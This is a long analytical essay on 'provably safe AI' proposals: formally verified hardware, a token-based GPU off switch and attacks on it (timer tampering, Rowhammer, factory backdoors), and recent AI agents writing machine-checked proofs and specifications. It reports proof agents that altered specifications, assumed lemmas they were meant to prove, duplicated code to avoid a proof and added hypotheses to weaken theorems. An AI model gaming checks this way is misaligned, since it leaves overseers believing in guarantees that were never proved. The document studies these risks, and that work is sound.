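Most of the programs that run on this hardware would not be neural networks, because proving anything about a large network is so hard. One method takes a range of inputs and calculates the range of possible outputs, but the calculated range can be too wide even for a simple function. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1 and the calculation treats the two x's as unrelated, it gives a range of −1 to 1. In a large network, such errors can accumulate until the bound is useless. Omohundro gives this example in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects, *Provably Safe AI* (2024). He writes that better provers can tighten the bounds, but that trying to bound a complex network may not be fruitful at all.

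Tegmark and Omohundro propose training a network and then extracting what it has learned as ordinary code. Networks learn well because small changes to their parameters produce small changes in their error, so training can improve them step by step. A search through all possible Python programs has no such gradient to follow. Once training has found a good algorithm, though, they see no reason why a conventional program should run it less efficiently.

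They suggest two ways to get the code. The network could write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down the law of gravity. Or a second AI could examine the first one's internals using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. They worry that only an AI of roughly human ability could do the first, and by then it might be too late. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, is more hopeful. He conjectures that the share of its knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence, pointing out that cats can't code at all and people can code a modest fraction of what they know.

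Even if the conjecture is true, the part of the network that isn't extracted could be what made it worth using. The extracted code also needs a specification. This is easy for a sorting program, whose output must contain the same items as the input, in order. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good translation or of what a pedestrian looks like, so a proof about a program that translates or detects pedestrians could cover only narrower properties, such as which files it may open. One commenter on the project list thought that demanding proofs for every dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

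### Which work goes to AI

AI would discover the algorithm, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark calls the last two steps "vericoding". People would write the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions. They would also write the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic about proofs partly because splitting a proof into lemmas can shrink the search for it. If a proof is 2n symbols long and each symbol has two options, there are 2²ⁿ candidates. A prover that can split the problem into two lemmas with proofs of length n has to search only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million, if the prover chooses the right lemmas. They also cite AI's progress on theorems from the Metamath library, of which it could prove 56.5 per cent in 2020 and 82.6 per cent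 in 2022.

In the 2023 paper, autoformalisation is mostly a source of training data for provers. Omohundro has since given it a larger role. He expects AI to translate engineering textbooks, manuals and design documents into formal models. Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine companies giving AI their existing documentation and code and getting verified replacements back. AI would then draft much of the specification too, and people would have to validate the draft.

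In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a review of the proposal, Bayesian Investor accepts human-written specifications while AI is near human level, but expects people to need an AI-generated approximation of what humanity would want on reflection soon after that.

### Does only proof work against a stronger adversary?

The paper's subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's. The argument for "only" has roughly these premises:

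1. Somebody will eventually use an AI more capable than any human to attack systems that people depend on.
2. If a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. Where no proof exists, there is a way to break the system.
3. A sufficiently capable attacker will find that way and use it.
4. No attacker can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
5. An attack that is impossible in the model is impossible in reality.

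The first premise is hard to dispute if AI keeps improving and anyone can download strong models. Tegmark and Omohundro support the second with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. They add that computers have finitely many states. If the axioms describe a machine completely, finiteness is enough without the theorem, because listing every state the machine can reach and confirming that each is safe would be a proof.

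But the list may be extremely long. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Shorter proofs often exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them, so a system can be safe without anyone ever having a proof of it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this possibility, and reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

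Tegmark and Omohundro claim that if a system guarantees a property, a proof of this exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical. In 2024, Omohundro complained that readers were getting the implication backwards and taking it to mean that formal methods can find the right rules for any safety property somebody might want. The actual claim is much weaker, because it describes systems that are already safe and gives no method for building one. Omohundro still calls the approach "not optional" because he thinks complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. That is a claim about engineering, and the history of software security supports it better than Gödel's results in logic do.

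The third premise fails in some important cases. Anyone who guesses a 256-bit key can get into the system it protects, so a way in exists. But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, and intelligence doesn't help an attacker guess a random key if the cipher has no weakness. The proposal depends on this exception because its contracts use digital signatures. Nobody has proved that the usual signature schemes are unbreakable. As Omohundro acknowledges, cryptographers add the missing assumptions as axioms, and anything that depends on a false one loses its guarantee. So even the proof-checking hardware would depend partly on an assumption that has evidence but no proof.

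The fourth premise is true in mathematics, and it holds in practice if the checker and the chip it runs on work correctly.

A proof that no attack exists within the model still doesn't show that no attack exists. A storm exceeds the tank's assumed inflow only by chance, but an attacker can read the proof, list its assumptions and go after the weakest. Omohundro himself cites Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps what the program wrote there. Rowhammer breaks that assumption, so the attacker may get the cryptographic keys even though the proof is valid.

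His remedy is to model the chip's materials and electromagnetism and prove which access patterns are dangerous. That would deal with Rowhammer, but Tegmark and Omohundro also cite a hidden capacitor that somebody could add at the factory as a backdoor. It charges a little each time a rare instruction runs, until it gives the attacker control. The proof has to cover manufacturing as well to rule this out.

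Tegmark and Omohundro want the regress to end at the laws of physics. In an earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that harm should be impossible according to those laws, because trying to prevent it is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. But nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole chip atom by atom, so designers have to use approximations, and the 2023 paper lists bounding the errors in these approximations as an open problem. Omohundro has also said that some standard steps in physics, such as the one from individual particles to the statistics of a gas, lack a general formal justification. They would have to be added as axioms, which he considers risky when there is an adversary.

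*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more radical worry that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. For a lock or a chip, this seems a smaller danger than modellers leaving out an ordinary effect.

Omohundro accepts that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. Proof can still eliminate whole classes of attack, which is very valuable, but the argument no longer shows that proof is the only path. Tegmark and Omohundro ask supporters of other approaches to explain how they guarantee success, though their own guarantee is also conditional. Choosing between approaches therefore requires estimating the risks that each one leaves.

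### An off switch for AI

One of the paper's examples is a GPU that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut down the AI by stopping the supply.

In one possible design, the chip sends the issuer a fresh random number and starts a timer. The issuer signs the number and returns it as a token that lets the chip run until the timer shows 60 minutes. If the timer never runs slower than 90 per cent of true speed, the chip stops at most 60/0.9 ≈ 67 minutes after the last signature, because the timer started before the issuer signed. An attacker who can halve the timer's speed can keep the chip running for up to two hours after the last signature, and one who can freeze the timer can keep it running indefinitely.

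The central requirement takes one line: no chip runs for more than 67 minutes after the issuer's last signature. To give that line a definite meaning, the specification and the world model together have to state:

- which chips the rule covers, and what counts as running
- whose signature makes a token valid, for which chip, and that the chip accepts it only once
- that nobody can forge a signature
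- how far the timer can drift, and at what temperatures and voltages
- who holds the signing key, and what happens if they lose it or sign under threat
- who may change the rule, and by what procedure
- what attackers can do to a chip they have stolen, including heat, radiation and magnetic fields
- what the chip does when it detects tampering, such as erasing its keys
- how often it may do so by mistake, since attackers could use false alarms to shut down a hospital
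- how anyone knows that the factory built the chip as designed

This is much longer than the tank's h ≤ 10, but nearly all of it concerns a single device and the people in charge of it. Engineers could start writing most of it today. They wouldn't need to define harm, because the rule places no limit on what the AI does while it has a valid token. The rule also doesn't cover copies of the AI on older chips.

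### How much of the world has to be modelled?

In the gatekeeper plan, the world model has to follow the AI's actions all the way to the people they might harm. Tegmark and Omohundro can sometimes stop much earlier, depending on the rule they want to enforce. Four of their examples show the range:

| Rule | What the world model has to contain |
|---|---|
| A program stops working after a set date | The chip, its clock and ways to tamper with them |
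| A program runs only in a certain area | The same, plus positioning signals and ways to fake them |
| A plane refuses to fly into buildings | How the plane flies, the weather, its sensors and where the buildings are |
| A DNA synthesiser makes only sequences that are safe for humans | What each sequence could do in a human body and how it could spread |

The first two rules require far less than the gatekeeper does, but the last requires at least as much biology. Omohundro has since said that deciding which DNA sequences are safe is not the kind of easy problem he and Tegmark are after, although the 2023 paper lists provable safety for humans among the barriers against the terrorists' virus. A GPU that runs only programs with proofs doesn't avoid the problem either. Proving that a program running a power grid won't hurt anyone requires a model of the grid and the people who depend on it.

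Extraction helps only partly here. Readable code makes it easier to prove what a controller will do, but a world model is still needed to predict how the grid will respond. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats the extraction of interpretable policies as a possible alternative to its own approach, and leaves open whether such policies or interpretable world models are easier to create in a given field.

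Where the proposal can use a narrower world model, that model has to be more detailed. A model of a power grid can usually treat the control computer as a component that works or fails with some probability, but a model of the off switch has to describe the inside of its control computer in enough detail to cover someone trying to break it.

### What they have built since

Most of the published work is on software. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is verifying a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal and the anonymity network Tor both use. The project's progress page, *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, lists specifications for 84 functions and complete proofs for 43.

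In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) presents one specification from this library. It describes a function that handles very large numbers, each stored in five 64-bit parts. The function's output must equal its input modulo a fixed prime, and the output and each of its parts must stay within certain bounds. A specialist can write such a specification quickly, and another can check it. In the same slides, Tegmark assigns the specifications to people and says that coding agents can write proofs.

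The Beneficial AI Foundation acknowledges that its proofs do not cover some risks, including attacks that measure timing or power use, hardware faults, and bugs in unverified libraries. Users also have to trust the compiler and Z3, an automated theorem prover, which contain far more code than a 300-line checker. Some of the omissions are the kind of physical attack that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to rule out in their 2023 paper.

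In April 2026, the foundation announced a larger project, Signal Shot, with Signal and the Lean FRO, which develops the proof assistant Lean. Lean FRO (2026) describes the aim as verifying both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. One group of proofs will show that the abstract protocols resist a modelled attacker, and another will show that individual functions compute what they should. The next stage has to connect the two groups, because a secure protocol and correct functions do not make a secure app if the functions implement a slightly different protocol.

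The hardware work consists mostly of proposals. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro recommends provable contracts as a replacement for liability law, which he expects to fail against AI that can hide its origins. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested a smaller first project, a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so a lockpicker learns nothing about the right key. Commenters immediately asked what "picking" means, and whether it includes inserting an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts.

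Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of that paper's co-authors. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a lock, proved that it resists mechanical picking and made at least three working copies. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The co-author later put his own chances of winning below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had.

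## Whether AI has made proofs cheap

Proofs have advanced much faster than locks. In August 2026 a team of AI agents wrote a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by September other agents had verified an operating-system kernel. (An agent is a language model that works in a loop, editing files and running programs until it finishes a task.) Both results support the first premise of the bet, that AI makes proofs easy to produce. How strongly they support it depends on what is being proved, and on whether one counts people's time or computing time.

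### How an agent searches for a proof

Suppose an agent has to prove that the storm-water tank's level h never exceeds 9.5 m after the controller orders the valve to close. A natural first attempt is to show that if h ≤ 9.5 now, then h ≤ 9.5 one step (a tenth of a minute) later. The checker rejects this, and its error message shows that the agent still has to prove that h ≤ 9.5 implies h + 0.1 ≤ 9.5, which is false. The agent then tries the barrier certificate from ARIA's workflow, h + τ ≤ 9.5, where τ is the number of minutes until the valve has shut. This inequality carries over from each step to the next, and the checker accepts it.

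A long proof takes thousands of such rounds. Some systems go one step at a time. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the next step, fixed rules repair common mistakes in it, and the search continues from there. General-purpose coding agents work more oddly. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes having an agent write and verify a small program. It guessed an entire proof before running the checker, was nearly always far off, and then changed the proof piece by piece until it passed. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, was most impressed that the agent would add a missing lemma in a different file when an error showed that one was needed, a task older proof automation leaves to people.

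A wrong guess wastes computing time, but it doesn't make the final proof less reliable. If a human reviewer wrongly passes one bad proof in 1,000, an agent that submits 10,000 bad proofs will get about ten through. A correct checker passes none, however many the agent submits. But if the checker has a bug, a long search is more likely to run into it than a short one, so it matters exactly what people have to trust.

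People who rely on an agent's proof have to trust that it proved the right statement. Spiwack's agent altered his specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated his whole program to avoid proving that a change to it was correct. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes an agent that added extra hypotheses to theorem statements, which made the theorems easier to prove and less useful. A proof checker doesn't catch this, because the agent has validly proved a different statement. The usual remedy is to keep the agreed statement where agents can't edit it and have a program compare it with what they proved.

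They also have to trust the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes. The proof assistant Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, which means trusting the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in one operation on text, where Lean's logical definition gave an empty string but the compiled code gave the whole original string. This mismatch produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, so Lean accepted a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company came across the bug while using an AI model to review code, and Lean's developers had fixed it completely five days after the report. Anyone who had asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one.

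Finally, users have to trust the checker's core, called the kernel, and the computer it runs on. De Moura (2026) says in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a suitable kernel is a few thousand lines long. Lean has several independent kernels written in different programming languages, so a false proof would have to exploit a separate bug in each kernel used to check it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

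Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on much other mathematics. A group at Imperial College London has been formalising it in Lean since 2024. The group has funding until 2029, and its goal for this phase is only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

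Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized the whole proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could pick an unproved statement, prove it assuming the statements it depended on, and leave those for other agents to prove. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

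People contributed very little mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, and some of these were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, but on the last evening one agent still found an error in a lemma that another had passed. Such an error wastes effort but cannot make the final theorem wrong, because nobody can finish a proof that needs a false lemma.

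The checks afterwards covered everything people have to trust. The team rebuilt the whole proof as one project and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool compared the theorem statement with a reference version, and a second kernel, written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof.

Anthropic says the project used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) but does not give a price. At a notional $50 per million, those tokens would cost about $300,000, not counting the text the agents read. *Clawristotle* (2026), a smaller project, formalised a theorem about plasma physics in 10 days with one mathematician and 229 human prompts. Its published computing cost was about $6,300, or 60 cents for each of its 10,445 lines.

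The second big result, the classification of finite simple groups, lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof is longer, taking up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many trivial ones, and one theorem needed a different proof from the published one.

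People did more here than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and they gave the agents an initial blueprint drawn from the literature. If all 31 had worked on each of the 24 days, they would have spent 744 person-days, or between three and four working years, not counting any preparation. The Feit–Thompson theorem, one ingredient of the classification, had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalise by hand, according to Han (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Han also reports that a Tsinghua-based team used AI to formalise that theorem and three later ones in seven months. Axiom announced a formalisation of the entire classification less than three months after that.

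Mathematicians had agreed on what the agents should prove long before either project. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line of school arithmetic. The classification takes more care, because a formal statement has to define 16 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and a wrong definition would change the theorem. But specialists have known for decades what these groups are, and there are textbooks to compare the definitions with. Someone who wants to prove that a power grid is safe has no such reference to check their definitions against.

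Proofs that are easy to produce can also take a lot of work to maintain. Around two in five theorem statements in the Fermat files repeat one from another file word for word. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. Building everything from scratch takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. This hardly matters for a theorem that will never change, but it would matter for a controller that engineers update every month, unless agents also do the repairs.

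### From benchmark programs to real ones

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications of small programs in *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) and tested nine language models on most of them. A model usually had five attempts to write a program and prove that it met the specification. In the languages Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, while a proof in Lean generally has to spell out more of them.

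| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

ARIA quotes the figures in the last column, which are higher than any one model achieved. Most of the programs needed fewer than 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were bad translations from a different language, so some of the successes were proofs of the wrong specification.

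These scores are already out of date, as one subset of the tasks shows. The Lean part includes 161 problems from an older benchmark called CLEVER, of which the nine models together solved 13, or 8.1 per cent. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the same problems to agents that could search Lean's library and keep working on a proof. The researchers judged about half of the reference specifications to be faulty, and the benchmark's creators agreed. The best agent wrote and verified a correct program for 92.3 per cent of the sound specifications. Even if all 13 of the earlier successes had been on sound specifications, the 2025 models would have solved only about a sixth of those. The agents had better tools and more time, so the comparison isn't only between models, but anyone who wants a verified program can use the tools too.

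A benchmark problem is a single function, whereas real software has many parts that rely on each other. In an early example with real software, Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, had Claude convert zlib, a very widely used compression library, from C to Lean with little guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data under 1 gibibyte, at any compression level, and decompressing it gives back the original. Nobody had asked for the size limit. De Moura explains that Claude had picked a bound that was enough to finish the proof. In the version that Lean FRO presented in June 2026, the caller sets the limit instead.

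It is less clear who wrote the specification. De Moura writes only that the key properties "were stated and proved". According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk about the project, the AI turned a plain-language requirement into a formal specification, which was then checked, by a person or a tool, before the coding started. The requirement is that decompression undoes compression, which any programmer would come up with. It is also quite weak on its own, because two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem and compress nothing. Part of the evidence that the Lean version does what zlib does comes from the old test suite.

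The proof held up well under attack. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation and had another Claude agent try to break the code, without telling it that the code was verified. In 105 million trial runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code. It did find a crash in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program runs on. Both bugs were outside what the theorem covered, but they could still matter to an attacker.

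### An operating-system kernel

zlib is sequential and has a clean public description. Operating-system kernels are harder, and in early 2026 language models were still doing badly on them. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* shows models failing to prove a theorem from the seL4 project, even after several rounds of error messages.

By September, agents had verified the whole of xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how many Claude agents worked in parallel, each with its own copy of the project. They edited specifications and proofs, ran the checker, merged their changes and resolved conflicts. The result is 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, eight times as many as the seL4 team wrote for its original proof.

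The agents could change the specifications of individual functions, but people mostly don't have to trust these. Suppose an agent writes that the memory allocator returns an empty page, when it really returns one containing old data. The agent will fail to prove this unless it corrects the specification. If it does correct it, and another part of the kernel relies on the page being empty, the proof of the top-level theorem breaks. People do have to trust the top-level theorem and the definitions it uses, including the model of the processor.

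The seL4 accounts did not separate proving invariants from working out which ones to state. AI agents can evidently do both when their work is checked against a fixed top-level theorem. So the higher estimate of proof's share in seL4, 88 per cent, seems the better guide to how much AI can take over.

The best published comparison of human effort with and without AI comes from Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a project that translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program verification from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. AI did 97 per cent without help. People then solved six very difficult cases in about two days, and AI finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the full task would have taken three person-months without AI, so AI reduced human labour about thirtyfold, not counting the work of building the tools.

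With p = 0.88 and s = 30, the formula from the seL4 example gives a total saving of nearly sevenfold, not far below the figure for s = 100. A textbook is easier than a kernel, and one project is weak evidence for the exact value of s, but the exact value matters little when s is this large.

Spiwack's trial is consistent with this, although he is fairly sceptical about the whole approach. He used an AI agent to build a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. This was considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks that writing the program without a proof would have been faster still. Much of the delay came from specification. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and each time he left something out of it, the agent spent a long time proving it or failing to.

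He also found the computing expensive. By his rough estimate, the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the program did, and he usually used up a week's allowance of tokens in less than two days. A cheaper model gave disastrous results. AI-generated proofs are therefore cheap compared with specialists, but companies that never paid for specialists will compare them with ordinary AI-written code, which is much cheaper.

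xv6 is thousands of times smaller than Linux, so size could still be an obstacle. The number of lines an agent team can produce no longer seems to be what limits it, since the finite-group proof is 27 times as long as the one for xv6. A bigger risk is that large programs nobody designed for verification have no clear top-level theorem to aim at. For software that does have one, the first premise now holds.

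### Controllers that are neural networks

All of these programs have parts that an agent can write lemmas about. A neural network is a long list of numbers, none of which has its own specification. The gatekeeper plan still needs proofs about trained networks that control physical equipment. The main technique for this is the learned certificate, which uses a second network to help prove a property of the first.

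One kind of certificate is the Lyapunov function. Suppose a controller tries to keep the level in the tank at 5 m, and e is the deviation from that level. A Lyapunov function V is zero when e is zero, positive otherwise, and falls at every step until e reaches zero. If the controller reduces the size of the deviation by at least a fifth each minute, V = e² works, because V then falls to at most 0.8² = 0.64 of its previous value. The level therefore approaches 5 m. Nobody can guess a suitable V for a drone or a walking robot, so engineers train a neural network to serve as V.

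When chance is involved, V may not fall at every step, so engineers instead require V to be a supermartingale, which means it never increases on average. If V is also never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V's starting value.

As an example, suppose the tank's level falls by 1 m each hour with probability 0.9 and rises by 1 m with probability 0.1. Take V = 9^(h − 10), which is 1 when the water reaches the brim at 10 m. A rise multiplies V by 9 and a fall divides it by 9, so after an hour its average value is

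0.1 × 9V + 0.9 × V/9 = 0.9V + 0.1V = V

V does not increase on average. If the level starts at 5 m, V starts at 9⁻⁵, so the probability that the tank fills to the brim before it runs dry is at most 1 in 59,049. That is the same form of guarantee as the bound of 1 in 10,000 in ARIA's thesis.

Training a certificate resembles proof search. A learner adjusts the network V on sample states until the conditions hold there. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where they fail. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and training repeats. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. A bad V only leads to another round of training, so nobody has to trust the learner.

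But the check takes a lot of computation, whereas checking a finished Lean proof takes comparatively little. The verifier has to cover infinitely many states. One way is to divide the region into cells and calculate, for each cell, a range that contains everything the networks could output. These ranges tend to be too wide, as in the example of x − x, so the cells have to be small. With 100 divisions per variable, a pendulum, which has two state variables (angle and speed), needs 10,000 cells. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has six variables and needs 10¹², and a system with 20 needs 10⁴⁰.

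Good verifiers subdivide only where they must, which greatly reduces the work but doesn't remove the exponential growth. By 2024, most published examples with a complete check had two to six state variables. Larger systems could be checked when they split into loosely connected parts, each with its own certificate. A national power grid has thousands of variables, and its parts are deliberately connected so that they affect one another.

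Agents that are good at mathematics might find a way around this. Somebody who understood the tank found the certificate h + τ, which covers every water level with two lines of algebra and no cells. An agent could look for similar structure in a larger system, or engineers could follow Tegmark and Omohundro and extract the controller as ordinary code, which would turn the problem into the kind that agents already solve. Neither has happened for anything like a grid. The first premise is therefore well supported for mathematics and for software with a clear specification, but it is still mostly a hope for the learned controllers that Dalrymple wanted the gatekeeper to certify.

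## Whether AI can make specifications cheap

In nearly all of these projects, someone had decided what the agents should prove before the agents started. The second premise of the bet is that AI will make this part take little effort too. It involves three tasks that people often lump together: drafting the specification in a formal language, validating that the draft means what people intended, and deciding what it should require. AI now does much of the drafting and helps with validation, but deciding what to require is about as hard as it was.

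### Sorting a list

Suppose the specification for a sorting program is only that the output is in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and adds the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

Even that requirement is easy to get wrong. If the drafter writes "every value in the input occurs in the output, and vice versa", a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still meet the specification, despite losing a duplicate. The drafter has to require that each value occurs equally often in both lists.

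For plain numbers, only one output now meets the specification, but the specification may still be incomplete. It allows a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. For 20 items there are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion a second. And if the items are patients with urgency scores, the program may put equally urgent patients in any order, so someone who has waited four hours could be placed behind someone who has just arrived.

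Drafting the specifications was easy, since each version takes a line or two. Validating them required noticing the empty list and the lost duplicate. The clinic has to decide whether waiting time should break ties, or whether urgency should come first at all, because even a perfect translator couldn't get those answers from the words "sort the patients".

### How well AI drafts

Two benchmarks evaluate AI-written specifications as well as proofs. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave models plain-language descriptions of 161 short functions. For each one, the model had to write a specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written one. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used 189 similar tasks and scored the specifications with a mixture of proofs and tests.

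Later work used better agents or harder material. Sosso and colleagues reran CLEVER in 2026. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) took 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and tested each specification on correct and incorrect answers. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used real software, giving an agent a user's report of a problem in a public Python project and requiring it to specify the correct behaviour. Three AI auditors then looked for faults in the specification.

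| Test | Material | Who or what judged the specification | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, 2025 | 161 short functions | Proof of equivalence to the human version | 1.9% |
| VERINA, 2025 | 189 short functions | Proofs and tests | 52.3% |
| CLEVER, 2026 rerun | The same 161 functions | Proof of equivalence to the human version | 41.6% |
| CLEVER, 2026 rerun | The same 161 functions | AI agents, whose verdicts the researchers inspected | 98.8% |
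| Verus-SpecGym, 2026 | 581 contest problems | Tests | 77.8% |
| SWE-Proof, 2026 | 500 reports from real projects | Three AI auditors | 56% |

In 2025, specifications looked like a smaller problem for AI than proofs. The best model on VERINA got 52.3 per cent of the specifications right but completed only 4.9 per cent of the proofs. Models have since become so much better at proofs that specifications are now often the harder part.

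The two figures for the CLEVER rerun are far apart mostly because the human specifications were bad. Thakur and colleagues report that annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each one and 15 minutes reviewing one another's work, yet 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. In 48 of those, the annotators made a slip in the formal language. Someone might mean "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item" but write "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest item", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Claude rarely made such slips, and its errors were mostly missing requirements.

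For another 13 functions, the description had more than one defensible reading, and the agents never found the human author's reading. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every admissible reading of the descriptions it had not yet matched, but this raised its matches among the 80 sound specifications only from 61 to 65.

For short functions, then, AI already drafts specifications at least as well as careful people do. It is less reliable on the contest problems, where the best model passed 77.8 per cent and the other frontier models passed between 51 and 58 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents often failed to specify problems they could already solve in code. They illustrate one kind of failure with a program that should return the first position of a number in a list. A specification that allows any position where the number occurs would accept an incorrect program.

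SWE-Proof is closest to ordinary work. In one task, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib complains that the axis doesn't adjust to fit the whole histogram. A correct specification says that the frame contains every point of the plot and that each of its four sides touches one. (Without the second half, a frame the size of a football pitch would pass.)

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications for all 500 tasks, and 56 per cent passed the audit. Most of the others were correct but incomplete, describing only some of the functions that had to change. The auditors found this fault in 42.5 per cent of all the specifications. An agent that wrote its own specification and verified its program against it solved about 85 per cent of the tasks, no more than an agent that did neither. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the agent solved 95 per cent. Part of that gain came from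 learning where to change the code, which alone raised the figure to 88 per cent.

AI also wrote the correct specifications, apart from a few that needed manual modelling. But the AI that wrote them had seen the right solution and the hidden tests, and it revised each draft until a series of checks passed. So the formal language doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since an agent that knows the right answer can usually state it formally. The difficulty seems to be working out everything a user's complaint implies when the agent has only the complaint. Newer models will probably score higher than 56 per cent, but they will have no right answer to consult when they specify a power grid that nobody has automated before.

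Whole systems with many interacting parts are harder to describe than single functions. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on such systems, and with the best of four prompting methods only 8.6 per cent of their attempts passed an automatic check. None of these was a leading closed model, so the result is little evidence about the frontier. *Specula* (2026) is more relevant because its developers worked with the strongest models. It cites a benchmark in which coding agents captured the essential behaviour of five real systems and reproduced known bugs. In its developers' own experience, though, agents often left out important behaviour or allowed states that the real system never reaches, and had even more trouble finding invariants. The agents that verified xv6 did find the invariants they needed, but they had a fixed top-level theorem to work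 towards.

One shortcut is to show the AI an existing program and ask for a specification that fits it. The system in *SpecAgent* (2026) does this well enough to complete 604 of 811 verification targets. But if the program has a bug, a specification drawn from it may require the buggy behavior. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies this danger by giving models a written requirement together with code that may or may not be correct. Companies that hand over their old code and documentation, as Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine, would take the same risk.

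### Checking a draft against what someone meant

A checker can decide whether a proof is correct, but Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can decide whether a specification is. Intent formalisation is his term for turning what a user wants into statements that a machine can check, anything from a few tests to a complete formal specification. He distinguishes it from autoformalisation because a user's request, unlike a theorem in a textbook, usually leaves things out.

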